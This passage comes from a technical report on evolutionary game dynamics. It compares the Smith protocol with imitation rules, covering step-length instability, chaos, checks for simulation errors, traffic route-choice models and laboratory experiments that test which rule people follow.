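| Smith | Chance of switching | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Imitation | Chance of copying a person once met | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Imitation | Whole chance of switching | 16 | −3 | 8 |

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos derived the slope for imitation, its instability threshold of 8 and the limit of 16. The other entries are unpublished calculations made for this report from the update formulas.

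The weaker cap permits steps that a single meeting can't produce. At δk = 16 and x = 3/4, all A-users switch to B in one step, although only a quarter of the people they might meet use B. An A-user who met a B-user would have to copy them with probability 16 × 1/4 = 4, which is impossible. The agent-based program in *Mean Dynamics* divides each gain by M − m, so it enforces the stricter cap automatically.

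With proper probabilities, both rules converge in this game, with one exception. Each Smith step multiplies the distance from p by 1 − δk(1 − x) or 1 − δkx, which lies between −1 and 1 unless p = 1/2 and δk is exactly 2. In that case, a population that starts with everyone using the same strategy switches back and forth forever. Under imitation with the stricter cap, a population that starts with both strategies in use never overshoots.

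### Chaos under both kinds of rule

If only the total switching probability is capped, imitation can become chaotic as well as overshoot. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that imitation converges for every permitted step when p is below 1/3 or above 2/3. Between these values, long steps make the equilibrium unstable, and they lead to chaos when p is between about 0.444 and 0.556. For p = 0.45, the equilibrium becomes unstable at δk ≈ 8.1, and the population then alternates between two values. The pattern becomes more complicated from δk ≈ 10.5, and a cycle of three values appears at δk ≈ 12.5, just below the limit of 13.2. In a one-dimensional system like this, a cycle of three guarantees chaos and cycles of all lengths.

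Bielawski and colleagues show that direct protocols can also produce chaos. For every anti-coordination game with two strategies, they find a protocol and a step length that make play chaotic. The protocol can be direct or imitative, although at p = 1/2 their proof relies on the imitative case.

Bielawski and colleagues use a specially constructed direct protocol, and they call such protocols artificial. In their example with p = 0.2, A-users switch to B with probability 1 when A's share is 25%, with probability 0.25 when it is 40%, and with probability 0.9 when it is 100%. The gain from switching rises steadily over this range, so agents respond less to a moderate gain than to a small one. Starting from 25%, A's share goes to 0, 100%, 10%, 60% and 23% over the next five steps. Bielawski and colleagues leave open whether the plain Smith protocol can produce chaos, but expect that this would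 need a more complex game. The calculation above supports them, since with two strategies and a linear payoff gap the plain protocol converges in every case but one, where it alternates between two states.

The examples for imitation are less contrived. When the equilibrium is at p = 1/2, every imitative protocol that treats the two strategies symmetrically becomes chaotic if the step is long enough. For other equilibria, chaos arises under a modified version of pairwise proportional imitation, in which agents respond more strongly to gains from switching in one direction than in the other.

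These results also assume a cap only on the overall probability of switching, not on the probability of copying someone once met. If the probability of copying someone once met can't exceed 1, neither pairwise proportional imitation nor this modified version overshoots in the games studied. The step lengths that make this natural rule chaotic are therefore unnatural, at least for agents who meet one person per step.

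### Several revisions on the same payoffs

Agents may revise many times before they receive new payoff information, as drivers do between updates of a bulletin board. No probability then exceeds 1, however long the interval δ between updates, so δ can be long enough to make both rules unstable.

If A's posted advantage stays at d throughout the interval, the share of B-users among direct searchers is multiplied by e^(−δd). The equilibrium becomes unstable when δk exceeds 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 1/2. Above this threshold, a higher current share of A always leads to a lower share at the next update. A continuous update with this property can swing between two values but cannot produce chaos.

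Imitators multiply the odds x/(1 − x) by e^(δd), because the replicator dynamic makes the odds grow at rate d. The update is then

x / (x + (1 − x)e^(δk(x − p))).

This is the multiplicative weights rule, which computer scientists use as a learning algorithm. Its equilibrium becomes unstable at 2/(p(1 − p)), twice the threshold for direct search, and for any p other than 1/2 its behavior becomes chaotic when δ is long enough. Imitators can therefore use older information than direct searchers before their equilibrium becomes unstable, but their behavior can be less predictable after that.

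The threshold for direct search and the link between posted payoffs and multiplicative weights are original calculations, but the chaos result comes from Falniowski and Mertikopoulos. For p = 0.45, they find a cycle of three values only at δk ≈ 55.5. In a game with k = 2, payoffs would have to stay unchanged for almost 28 time units, so this kind of chaos is unlikely to matter in most simulations.

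### What chaos implies about a typical path

"Chaos" in these theorems means Li–Yorke chaos. A system is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting states from which any two paths come arbitrarily close and move apart again, infinitely often. In one dimension, this also implies that on some set of states, tiny initial differences grow large.

Chaos in this sense doesn't imply that a typical path is chaotic. The set of starting points that produce chaotic behavior can be uncountable and still have zero length, so a randomly chosen start would almost never belong to it. Bielawski and colleagues point out that nearly every path in a chaotic system might converge to equilibrium. In a simulation of their modified imitation rule with p = 0.25, a stable equilibrium and a chaotic region coexist, and the starting share determines which one the population reaches.

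*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) studies typical paths under multiplicative weights. If p is a fraction and the step is long enough, almost every path settles into a cycle, which has five values when p is 2/5, although the system is chaotic. For other step lengths, numerical experiments suggest that paths can keep wandering. Even then, A's share averages p over time from every interior start, and the long-run averages of payoffs and social cost can also be predictable.

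Pairwise proportional imitation at p = 1/2 and δk = 16 is a case where typical paths do wander. Writing x = (1 + cos θ)/2 turns the update into

θ → 3θ,

so each step triples any small difference in the angle. A population that starts with 30% A-users has 98.6% after eight steps, while one that starts with 30.01% has 45.1%. No one could forecast the share for long, but its distribution is known exactly. From almost every start, the share is below 10% or above 90% for about 41% of the time.

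### Losing a strategy for good

In a finite population, the last user of a strategy may switch to another. Imitators can then never recover the lost strategy, but direct searchers can still draw it from the list of available strategies.

Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, study players who all revise in the same round. A path goes out of use if all its users leave and nobody joins. If nobody joins and each user leaves independently with probability 0.2, the chance of losing the path in that round is 20% with one user but only 0.03% with five. For networks of parallel links in which an empty link has no delay, they prove that the risk of losing a link is negligible over any reasonable number of rounds when there are many players. With linear delays, the expected delay in the state that imitation reaches is also within a constant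 factor of the optimum.

To guarantee a Nash equilibrium in the long run, Ackermann and colleagues let players occasionally sample paths directly. This is the finite-population counterpart of a replicator dynamic with a small weight on direct comparison.

The risk of losing a strategy also depends on details of the imitation rule that the mean dynamic does not capture. In the Hawk-Dove game with one agent revising at a time, pairwise proportional imitation never loses a strategy if agents compare expected payoffs, because no agent leaves the strategy with the higher payoff. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, agents also copy others with lower payoffs. With K = 3 and an even split at the start, one of the two strategies disappears after an average of 3.8 time units in a population of 10 agents and 12 time units in a population of 20. Both rules have the same replicator equation as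 their mean dynamic, which predicts that half the population will remain Hawks.

Standard rock-paper-scissors is riskier still, because the replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium without returning to it after a disturbance. Random fluctuations can therefore carry a finite population away from it until one move is lost. If Scissors disappears first, Paper beats Rock and everyone ends up playing Paper. Imitators keep playing Paper, although Scissors would win every match. Under the Smith protocol, the first agent to draw Scissors as a candidate move can gain by switching to it.

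### How long the equation stays accurate

For the equation to approximate a simulation well, the population must be large and the period limited. *Mean Dynamics* adds that few agents must revise in each tick. Even a short period can be too long if the population starts near a boundary between two outcomes.

The chapter uses a coordination game in which two A-users get 1 each, two B-users get 2 each, and mismatched agents get nothing. B does better on average when more than a third of the population uses it. Suppose 30% use B and agents follow pairwise proportional imitation, comparing the results of single matches. The mean dynamic is the replicator dynamic, so it predicts everyone will end up using A.

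A finite population may cross the boundary by chance. When one agent revises at a time, the probability that everyone ends up using B is 37% with 10 agents, about 19% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000. If agents compare expected payoffs instead, the population cannot cross the boundary under imitation or the Smith protocol, because below one third only B-users have a reason to switch. A modeller should therefore run a simulation many times and report how often each outcome occurs, rather than compare one run with the equation.

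### Step lengths for traffic models

Traffic models usually advance one day at a time, so the modeller needs a step that never moves more drivers off a route than are using it. Liu and Smith (2015), in *Route choice and traffic signal control*, give a simple sufficient condition:

δ ≤ 1/(nM),

where n is the number of routes and M is the highest cost that any route can reach. A driver can save at most M by changing to any one route, so her total chance of leaving is at most δnM, which is at most 1.

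The rule is safe but stricter than necessary. In the earlier two-route network, M is 12.25, so the rule requires δ to be at most 0.041. The largest possible saving there is only 7.25, so flows stay non-negative up to δ = 0.138.

Non-negative flows don't guarantee convergence. Liu and Smith prove that if costs never fall as traffic rises, a small enough step brings traffic close to equilibrium in a finite number of days. How small the step must be can depend on the starting flows, so a step that works for some starting flows may be too large for others.

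They also remove the oddity that He and colleagues found in networks where drivers make two choices in a row. Drivers may swap only between routes that separate once and rejoin once, so in the earlier example, a driver on A then C can no longer change both roads at once. Drivers now leave A at the same rate, 0.5, in both traffic patterns.

Players need lower switching probabilities when delay rises steeply with traffic. Ackermann and colleagues consider two links, one with constant delay and one whose delay is proportional to the d-th power of its traffic. Without a correction, the expected rise in delay on the second link would overshoot the balance by a factor of about d, so they divide each switching probability by d. With this correction and a further adjustment for nearly empty links, imitation settles without systematic overshooting. If the highest delay is fixed, the time until most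 players have close to the average delay grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

Individual drivers may have no reason to be so cautious. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) examines computers that choose network paths using outdated delay information and switch with a probability linear in the delay difference. A switching rate of 0.1 avoids overshooting, while 0.5 produces swings. At either rate, a computer can do better by departing from the rule the others follow. A modeller who chooses a low rate to make the simulation stable is therefore also assuming something about how agents behave.

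### Checks that expose a faulty simulation

The most useful check on a simulation is to halve the step and run it again. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the Smith dynamic converges, but an Euler simulation with steps of 0.1 ends in a permanent cycle. Each step follows a straight line where the true path curves inwards, so it lands slightly too far out. Near the equilibrium, this error cancels the dynamic's weak pull towards the centre, so each strategy's share keeps moving between about 26% and 41%. With steps of 0.01, the cycle is roughly a tenth as wide. A genuine cycle, such as the one in bad rock-paper-scissors, stays the same size when the step is reduced.

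Another test is to track a quantity whose behaviour is known. Under the replicator dynamic in the standard game, the product of the three shares should stay constant. One Euler step of 0.1 from shares of 50%, 30% and 20% lowers it from 0.03 to 0.02998. Over many steps these small errors accumulate, and near the equilibrium they double the population's distance from it about every 42 time units. For traffic, Liu and Smith use a version of Ψ, the function from the earlier convergence proof. Their version counts only the swaps their model permits, and under their conditions it should fall when the step is short enough.

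A modeller can test whether a program applies the revision rule correctly by starting it in a state where nobody uses the strategy with the highest payoff. That strategy must gain users under the Smith protocol but stay at exactly zero under pure imitation. If it appears under imitation, the program is drawing candidates from the list of strategies instead of from the population, or adding mutation.

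A simulation can also delete a strategy by mistake, which is harder to notice. Some programs replace negative shares with zero, which hides a step that is too long and, under imitation, removes the strategy permanently. Rounding can also remove a strategy. Standard floating-point numbers can't represent a positive value below about 10^(−324), so a share that shrinks at a proportional rate of 1 becomes zero after about 745 time units. In games where imitation brings strategies close to extinction and back, the program should store the logarithms of the shares.

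Timing errors show up in a game where one strategy always has a payoff of 1 and the other 0. With a revision probability of 0.05, the better strategy should rise from 1% to 50% in about 14 ticks under the direct rule and a little over 90 under imitation. If a large population takes half or twice as long, the program probably has a wrong scaling factor.

Random fluctuations around a stable equilibrium should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size, as they did in the earlier Hawk-Dove simulation. If they don't shrink, agents may be sharing random draws that should be independent.

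In small populations, the program must also account for how an agent's own move changes the payoffs. Suppose 11 drivers use two roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. With 6 on one road and 5 on the other, a driver on the busier road seems to save 1 by switching, but her arrival would raise the other road's delay to 6. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compare a driver's current delay with the delay she would face after switching. A program that omits this correction keeps moving drivers between the roads even though none of them gains.

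## Testing which rule people follow

If two strategies offer the same payoff gain, people who follow pairwise proportional imitation switch to the one with twice as many users at twice the rate, while people who follow the Smith protocol switch to both at the same rate. Records of which strategies people switch between can therefore distinguish the two rules.

### The prediction that separates the rules

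Let N_ij be the number of people who switch from strategy i to strategy j in one period, N_i the number who used i at the start, and G the amount by which j pays more. If people compare directly with weight b and imitate with weight a, the expected number of switches is

N_ij = N_i G (b + a x_j).

Dividing by N_i G leaves b + a x_j, so a plot of N_ij/(N_i G) against j's share, x_j, should be a straight line. The line is flat under the Smith protocol, rises from the origin under pure imitation, and rises from a positive intercept under a mixture of the two.

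Suppose that 300 of 1,000 drivers use a slow route and could each save one unit of time on a faster one. If b is 0.1 for Smith drivers and a is 0.3 for imitators, the two rules give the same switching rate when a third of all drivers use the faster route.

| Users of the faster route | Expected switches, Smith | Expected switches, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 30 | 9 |
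| 333 | 30 | 30 |
| 600 | 30 | 54 |

The predictions are within 10% of each other when the faster route has between 300 and 367 users. If drivers decide independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 5, so a single day's count can't distinguish an expected 27 switches from 30. It would take about 12 days for the difference to reach two standard errors. With 100 users on the faster route, one day would usually be enough. Data from a population near equilibrium are of little use because the shares hardly change, so x_j acts like a constant.

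In games with only two strategies, imitation can also be indistinguishable from direct comparison. In the Hawk-Dove game, if the share x of Hawks is above one half, Doves earn G = 2x − 1 more than Hawks. An imitating Hawk switches at rate (1 − x)G, which equals ½(1 − G)G. A direct rule with this response to the gain would produce exactly the same switches. A researcher can separate the two rules only by changing the payoffs, for example by charging Hawks a fee, so that the same gain occurs at different shares of Hawks.

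The two rules differ most clearly in how they treat unused strategies, but people may also try unused strategies at random. The researcher should therefore include some unused strategies that pay less than those in use. Under the Smith protocol, an unused strategy gains users only if it pays more than a strategy in use.

Random switching can also distort the plot. If each person switches to j by mistake at rate 0.02, then at a gap of 0.1 these mistakes add 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 to the height of the line. That is twice the value of b in the example, so mistakes could look like strong evidence of direct comparison. Switches to worse strategies help measure the error rate, because neither rule allows them.

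### What participants could see

The information on participants' screens largely determines which rule they can follow. Participants who see every option's payoff but nobody else's choices can't copy, while those who see only what a few others did and earned can't look up the payoff of an option that none of those people used.

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran 12 laboratory sessions, each with 18 students who chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. Participants learned their own travel time, and in half the sessions they also learned the time on the other road. In *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018) used a phone app to collect one choice a day from 268 people for 26 days. Each morning, participants saw the previous day's travel times on all three paths, but not how many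 people had used them.

Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, had 120 people play an attacker-defender game in which they could adjust their strategies continuously. In their rock-paper-scissors experiment, Cason and colleagues showed groups of eight a heat map of the payoff to every possible mixture of moves.

Participants knew much less in the experiment in *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005). The 162 participants played a market game for 60 rounds without knowing how actions determined payoffs. After each round, they saw the actions and payoffs of two or four other people.

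| Experiment | Payoffs of options not chosen | Other people's choices | Rule participants could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues, own time only | Hidden | Hidden | Neither |
| Selten and colleagues, both times | Shown | Hidden | Direct comparison |
| Ye and colleagues | Shown | Hidden | Direct comparison |
| Stephenson | Shown | Hidden | Direct comparison |
| Cason and colleagues | Shown | Only the average | Direct comparison |
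| Apesteguia and colleagues | Shown only if an observed person chose them | Shown for two or four people | Imitation |

None of these experiments let participants choose between looking up options and watching individual people, so none directly tests the Smith protocol against pairwise proportional imitation. No such test appears to exist.

### The closest comparison

Ye and colleagues come closest, because they fitted both formulas to the same data. They measured the net movement between each pair of paths, so moves in opposite directions cancelled out. One of their models is Smith's, in which the flow from a slower path r to a faster path s is proportional to f_r(c_r − c_s), where f is the number of users and c is the travel time. In another, which traffic researchers call first-in-first-out, the flow is proportional to f_r f_s(c_r − c_s), which has the same form as the net flow under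 pairwise proportional imitation.

The imitation formula predicted the next day's movements slightly better than Smith's formula, with a root-mean-square error of 7.96 people compared with 8.25. A third model, which does not use the number of users, had an error of 8.13. The imitation formula predicted a path's flow to within 10 people in 52 of 72 cases, and Smith's formula did so in 51.

If the 72 errors were independent and normally distributed, the data would favour the imitation formula by about 13 to 1. The evidence is probably weaker, because the three pairs of paths on each day involve the same participants.

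The fitted effect of crowding also favours the imitation formula. When Ye and colleagues allowed the flow in Smith's formula to have any exponent, the best fit was f_r to the power −0.69, whereas Smith's rule requires an exponent of 1. Imitation could explain a negative exponent. Suppose 179 people divide between paths r and s. If 100 of them are on r, the product f_r f_s is 7,900, but if 110 are, it is 7,590. For the same difference in travel time, imitation therefore predicts that fewer people leave r when it is more crowded. But the fitted exponents reduced the error of Smith's formula only to 8.10, so the data don't determine them precisely.

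Participants couldn't see anyone else's choice on the app, so a better fit for the imitation formula doesn't show that they imitated. Some may have told each other what they chose, since most were students at the same university, but another kind of behaviour could have produced similar flows.

The network also made the test harder. At equilibrium, each path has about 89 users, and the two formulas make nearly the same predictions when flows are close to equal. With the fitted coefficients, they agree exactly when the faster path has about 67 users. If it had only 10, Smith's formula would predict almost seven times as much movement as the imitation formula. When Ye and colleagues simulated the whole 26 days, the two formulas predicted almost the same flows, and neither reproduced the observed fluctuations.

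The payments didn't match either model's payoffs. Only people on the fastest path won money, so someone on a path one minute slower earned no more than someone on a path an hour slower. Even so, movement between paths rose almost in proportion to the time difference, with a fitted exponent of 0.99 in Smith's formula and 0.92 in the imitation formula.

Ye and colleagues also checked positive correlation, which they call rational behaviour adjustment. On 17 of 25 days, participants moved towards paths that had been faster. Both rules predict this, so the result doesn't help us choose between them.

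### When people see only what others earned

Apesteguia and colleagues studied imitation by varying whom participants could observe. In each round, three people competed as firms in a market, and their payoffs depended on how much each produced. In one treatment, participants could observe their two competitors. In another, they could observe two people who had the same role in other markets, and in a third, they could observe both groups.

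Whom people observe matters because high output hurts rivals more than the firm that chooses it. If all three firms choose the equilibrium output, each earns 900. If one chooses the highest output, it earns 800 and its competitors earn 600 each. Competitors who copy the most successful firm in their market will therefore raise their output, even though doing so reduced that firm's own profit. Someone who observes the same role in another market can see that the equilibrium output earns 900 there.

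Average profits over the last 30 rounds were 605 when participants saw their competitors, 805 when they saw people in the same role and 691 when they saw both. Imitation predicts this order, and all the differences were statistically significant. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, similarly found more competition when firms saw each rival's actions and profits than when they saw only average actions.

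Individual choices also depended on the payoff gap. Among participants who switched, a gap 100 points larger raised the chance of choosing the best observed action by 5.5 percentage points when they saw competitors, 2.5 when they saw people in the same role and 1.6 when they saw both. After accounting for the gap, their own payoff had little effect on this choice. This supports pairwise proportional imitation over rules that use only one person's payoff. But at the same gap, participants with low payoffs were more likely to switch, as expected if dissatisfaction drives imitation.

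People often did not imitate. In 41.5% of decisions in the same-role treatment, participants switched to an action that nobody they observed had just used. This share was 33.1% when they saw competitors and 26.5% when they saw both groups. The last share is lower partly because people who observe more players see more of the five actions, which leaves fewer unobserved actions to switch to.

These switches contradict pure imitation, but they don't support the Smith protocol either, because participants didn't know the current payoff of an action they hadn't observed. They were experimenting or relying on memory. About 10% of participants were almost pure imitators, who either kept their action or copied the best one they saw in more than 80% of decisions.

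The experiment provides little evidence about the factor x_j, because the researchers decided how many people each participant observed, and participants usually copied the best of them instead of considering one at random. The results support how pairwise proportional imitation models the response to payoffs, but not its assumption that people consider actions in proportion to their use.

Imitation may also be a temporary response to having little information. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) studied a market game in which participants saw every firm's output and profit but not the payoff function. Markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds, as imitation predicts. By round 100, behaviour had begun to change, and output later fell far below the equilibrium level. Fitted models suggest that participants stopped copying the most profitable rival,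 a change that would not have shown up in a 50-round experiment.

### Switches to worse options

Under both rules, agents never switch to a strategy that pays less. Stephenson compared the Smith, best response and logit dynamics in his game between attackers and defenders, where participants saw the current payoffs of both their strategies. They switched to the better strategy more often than to the worse one, but still switched to the worse one frequently. This contradicts the Smith protocol and exact best response, and fits the logit model. However, payoffs changed continuously, so a participant who reacted slightly late could have switched to a strategy that had just become worse.

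The logit model also fits the size of the cycles. The only equilibrium is an even split within each group. The Smith dynamic converges to it only if participants gain nothing from choosing the same target as their own group. With even a small gain, it cycles permanently, whereas the logit dynamic can still converge. The average distance from equilibrium was 0.067 with no gain, 0.071 with a small one and 0.226 with a large one. The first two distances don't differ significantly, although a small cycle would be hard to detect.

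In the road experiment, Selten and colleagues classified 44% of participants as mainly leaving a road after a low payoff, and 14% as mainly leaving after a high one. The second group may have expected a good result to attract others to the road, a kind of forecasting that neither protocol includes. If a researcher combines the two groups in one regression, their responses partly cancel, and the population seems less sensitive to payoffs than most of its members are.

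On average, almost exactly six drivers used the side road, the equilibrium number, but the number varied throughout the 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Showing participants the travel time on the road they had not chosen reduced road changes from 4.8 to 4.3 per round. Selten and colleagues suggest that participants who saw both times no longer had to try the other road to learn about it.

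Newer experiments also found persistent fluctuations. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports on 17 groups who made 75 to 110 choices each, in eight settings with 16 or 24 participants. Participants couldn't communicate, but they knew that travel time rose with traffic. Traffic kept oscillating, and two patterns of behaviour didn't fit existing models well.

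Cason and colleagues found cycles even in a version of rock-paper-scissors where both the Smith and replicator dynamics converge. Play remained about 0.1 away from equilibrium. In groups of only eight people, random choices could keep such a cycle going, even if the same rule would converge in a large population.

In the unstable version, the cycles were much smaller than the replicator dynamic predicts. This is evidence against the replicator dynamic, but it doesn't show that people follow the Smith dynamic, because best response with errors also produces smaller cycles. Cason and colleagues favour that explanation and didn't test the Smith dynamic.

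They found no significant cycles in the stable game when everyone moved at the same time in separate rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It corrects the method of counting cycles and reports significant cycles in all such treatments.

### Inertia, habit and best response

Inertia alone doesn't make the two rules harder to distinguish. If everyone reconsiders half as often, a and b both halve and the line keeps its shape. Habit is a bigger problem because its strength varies between people. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, four of the 216 participants never changed roads.

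Suppose 50 people always use route A, while its other users follow the Smith protocol and leave with probability 0.2. If A has 100 users, 10 leave. If it has 200 users, 30 leave. Doubling the number of users triples the number of switches, so a researcher who saw only the totals might wrongly reject the Smith protocol. The researcher could identify the habitual users by following individuals over time.

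Choosing by past success can also look like habit. Selten and colleagues reproduced six features of their data with simulated players who favoured whatever had earned high payoffs before, without looking up the other road's time or copying anyone. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because only one of the 12,100 combinations of starting values they tried matched all six features.

Best response, which ignores the size of the gain, is another possible explanation. In Lim and Neary (2016), *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, participants in a large coordination game mostly chose the best response to the previous round, and deviations became rarer over time. The deviations depended on the payoff to the best response but not on the payoff to the alternative. This doesn't fit the standard logit model, in which mistakes depend on the difference between the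 two. In the data from Ye and colleagues, the response was nearly proportional to time differences, which is evidence against exact best response in that setting.

The number of options may also help show which rule people follow. *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice* (2021) reports that participants changed routes more often when they had more routes available. Smith's formula without a sampling factor predicts this if the additional routes are better than the current one. But people who choose at random also change routes more often when there are more alternatives, so the result doesn't show that participants compared payoffs directly.

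### Roads that close, reopen or open for the first time

When a road closes, its users have to switch whatever they think of the alternatives, so their first move is weak evidence of which rule they follow. Later moves between the remaining roads are better evidence, especially if one of those roads is fast but had few users before the closure.

A new road comes closer to the ideal test because nobody uses it at first. Fast early growth in traffic would suggest direct comparison, and slow early growth would suggest imitation. But the road's time advantage shrinks as it fills up, and slow early growth could also mean that drivers hadn't yet heard about it. A reopened road is harder to interpret because former users may return to it from memory.

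For this test, a researcher would need to track individual vehicles and know what travel times their drivers could see. Traffic counts are not enough because they show only the net change. If 40 drivers move from road A to road B and 35 move the other way, each road's count changes by only five.

No field study appears to have compared the Smith and imitation rules after a road closure or bridge collapse. Ye and colleagues cite He and Liu's 2012 work on traffic after an unexpected disruption, and they suggest studying disruptions in further virtual experiments.
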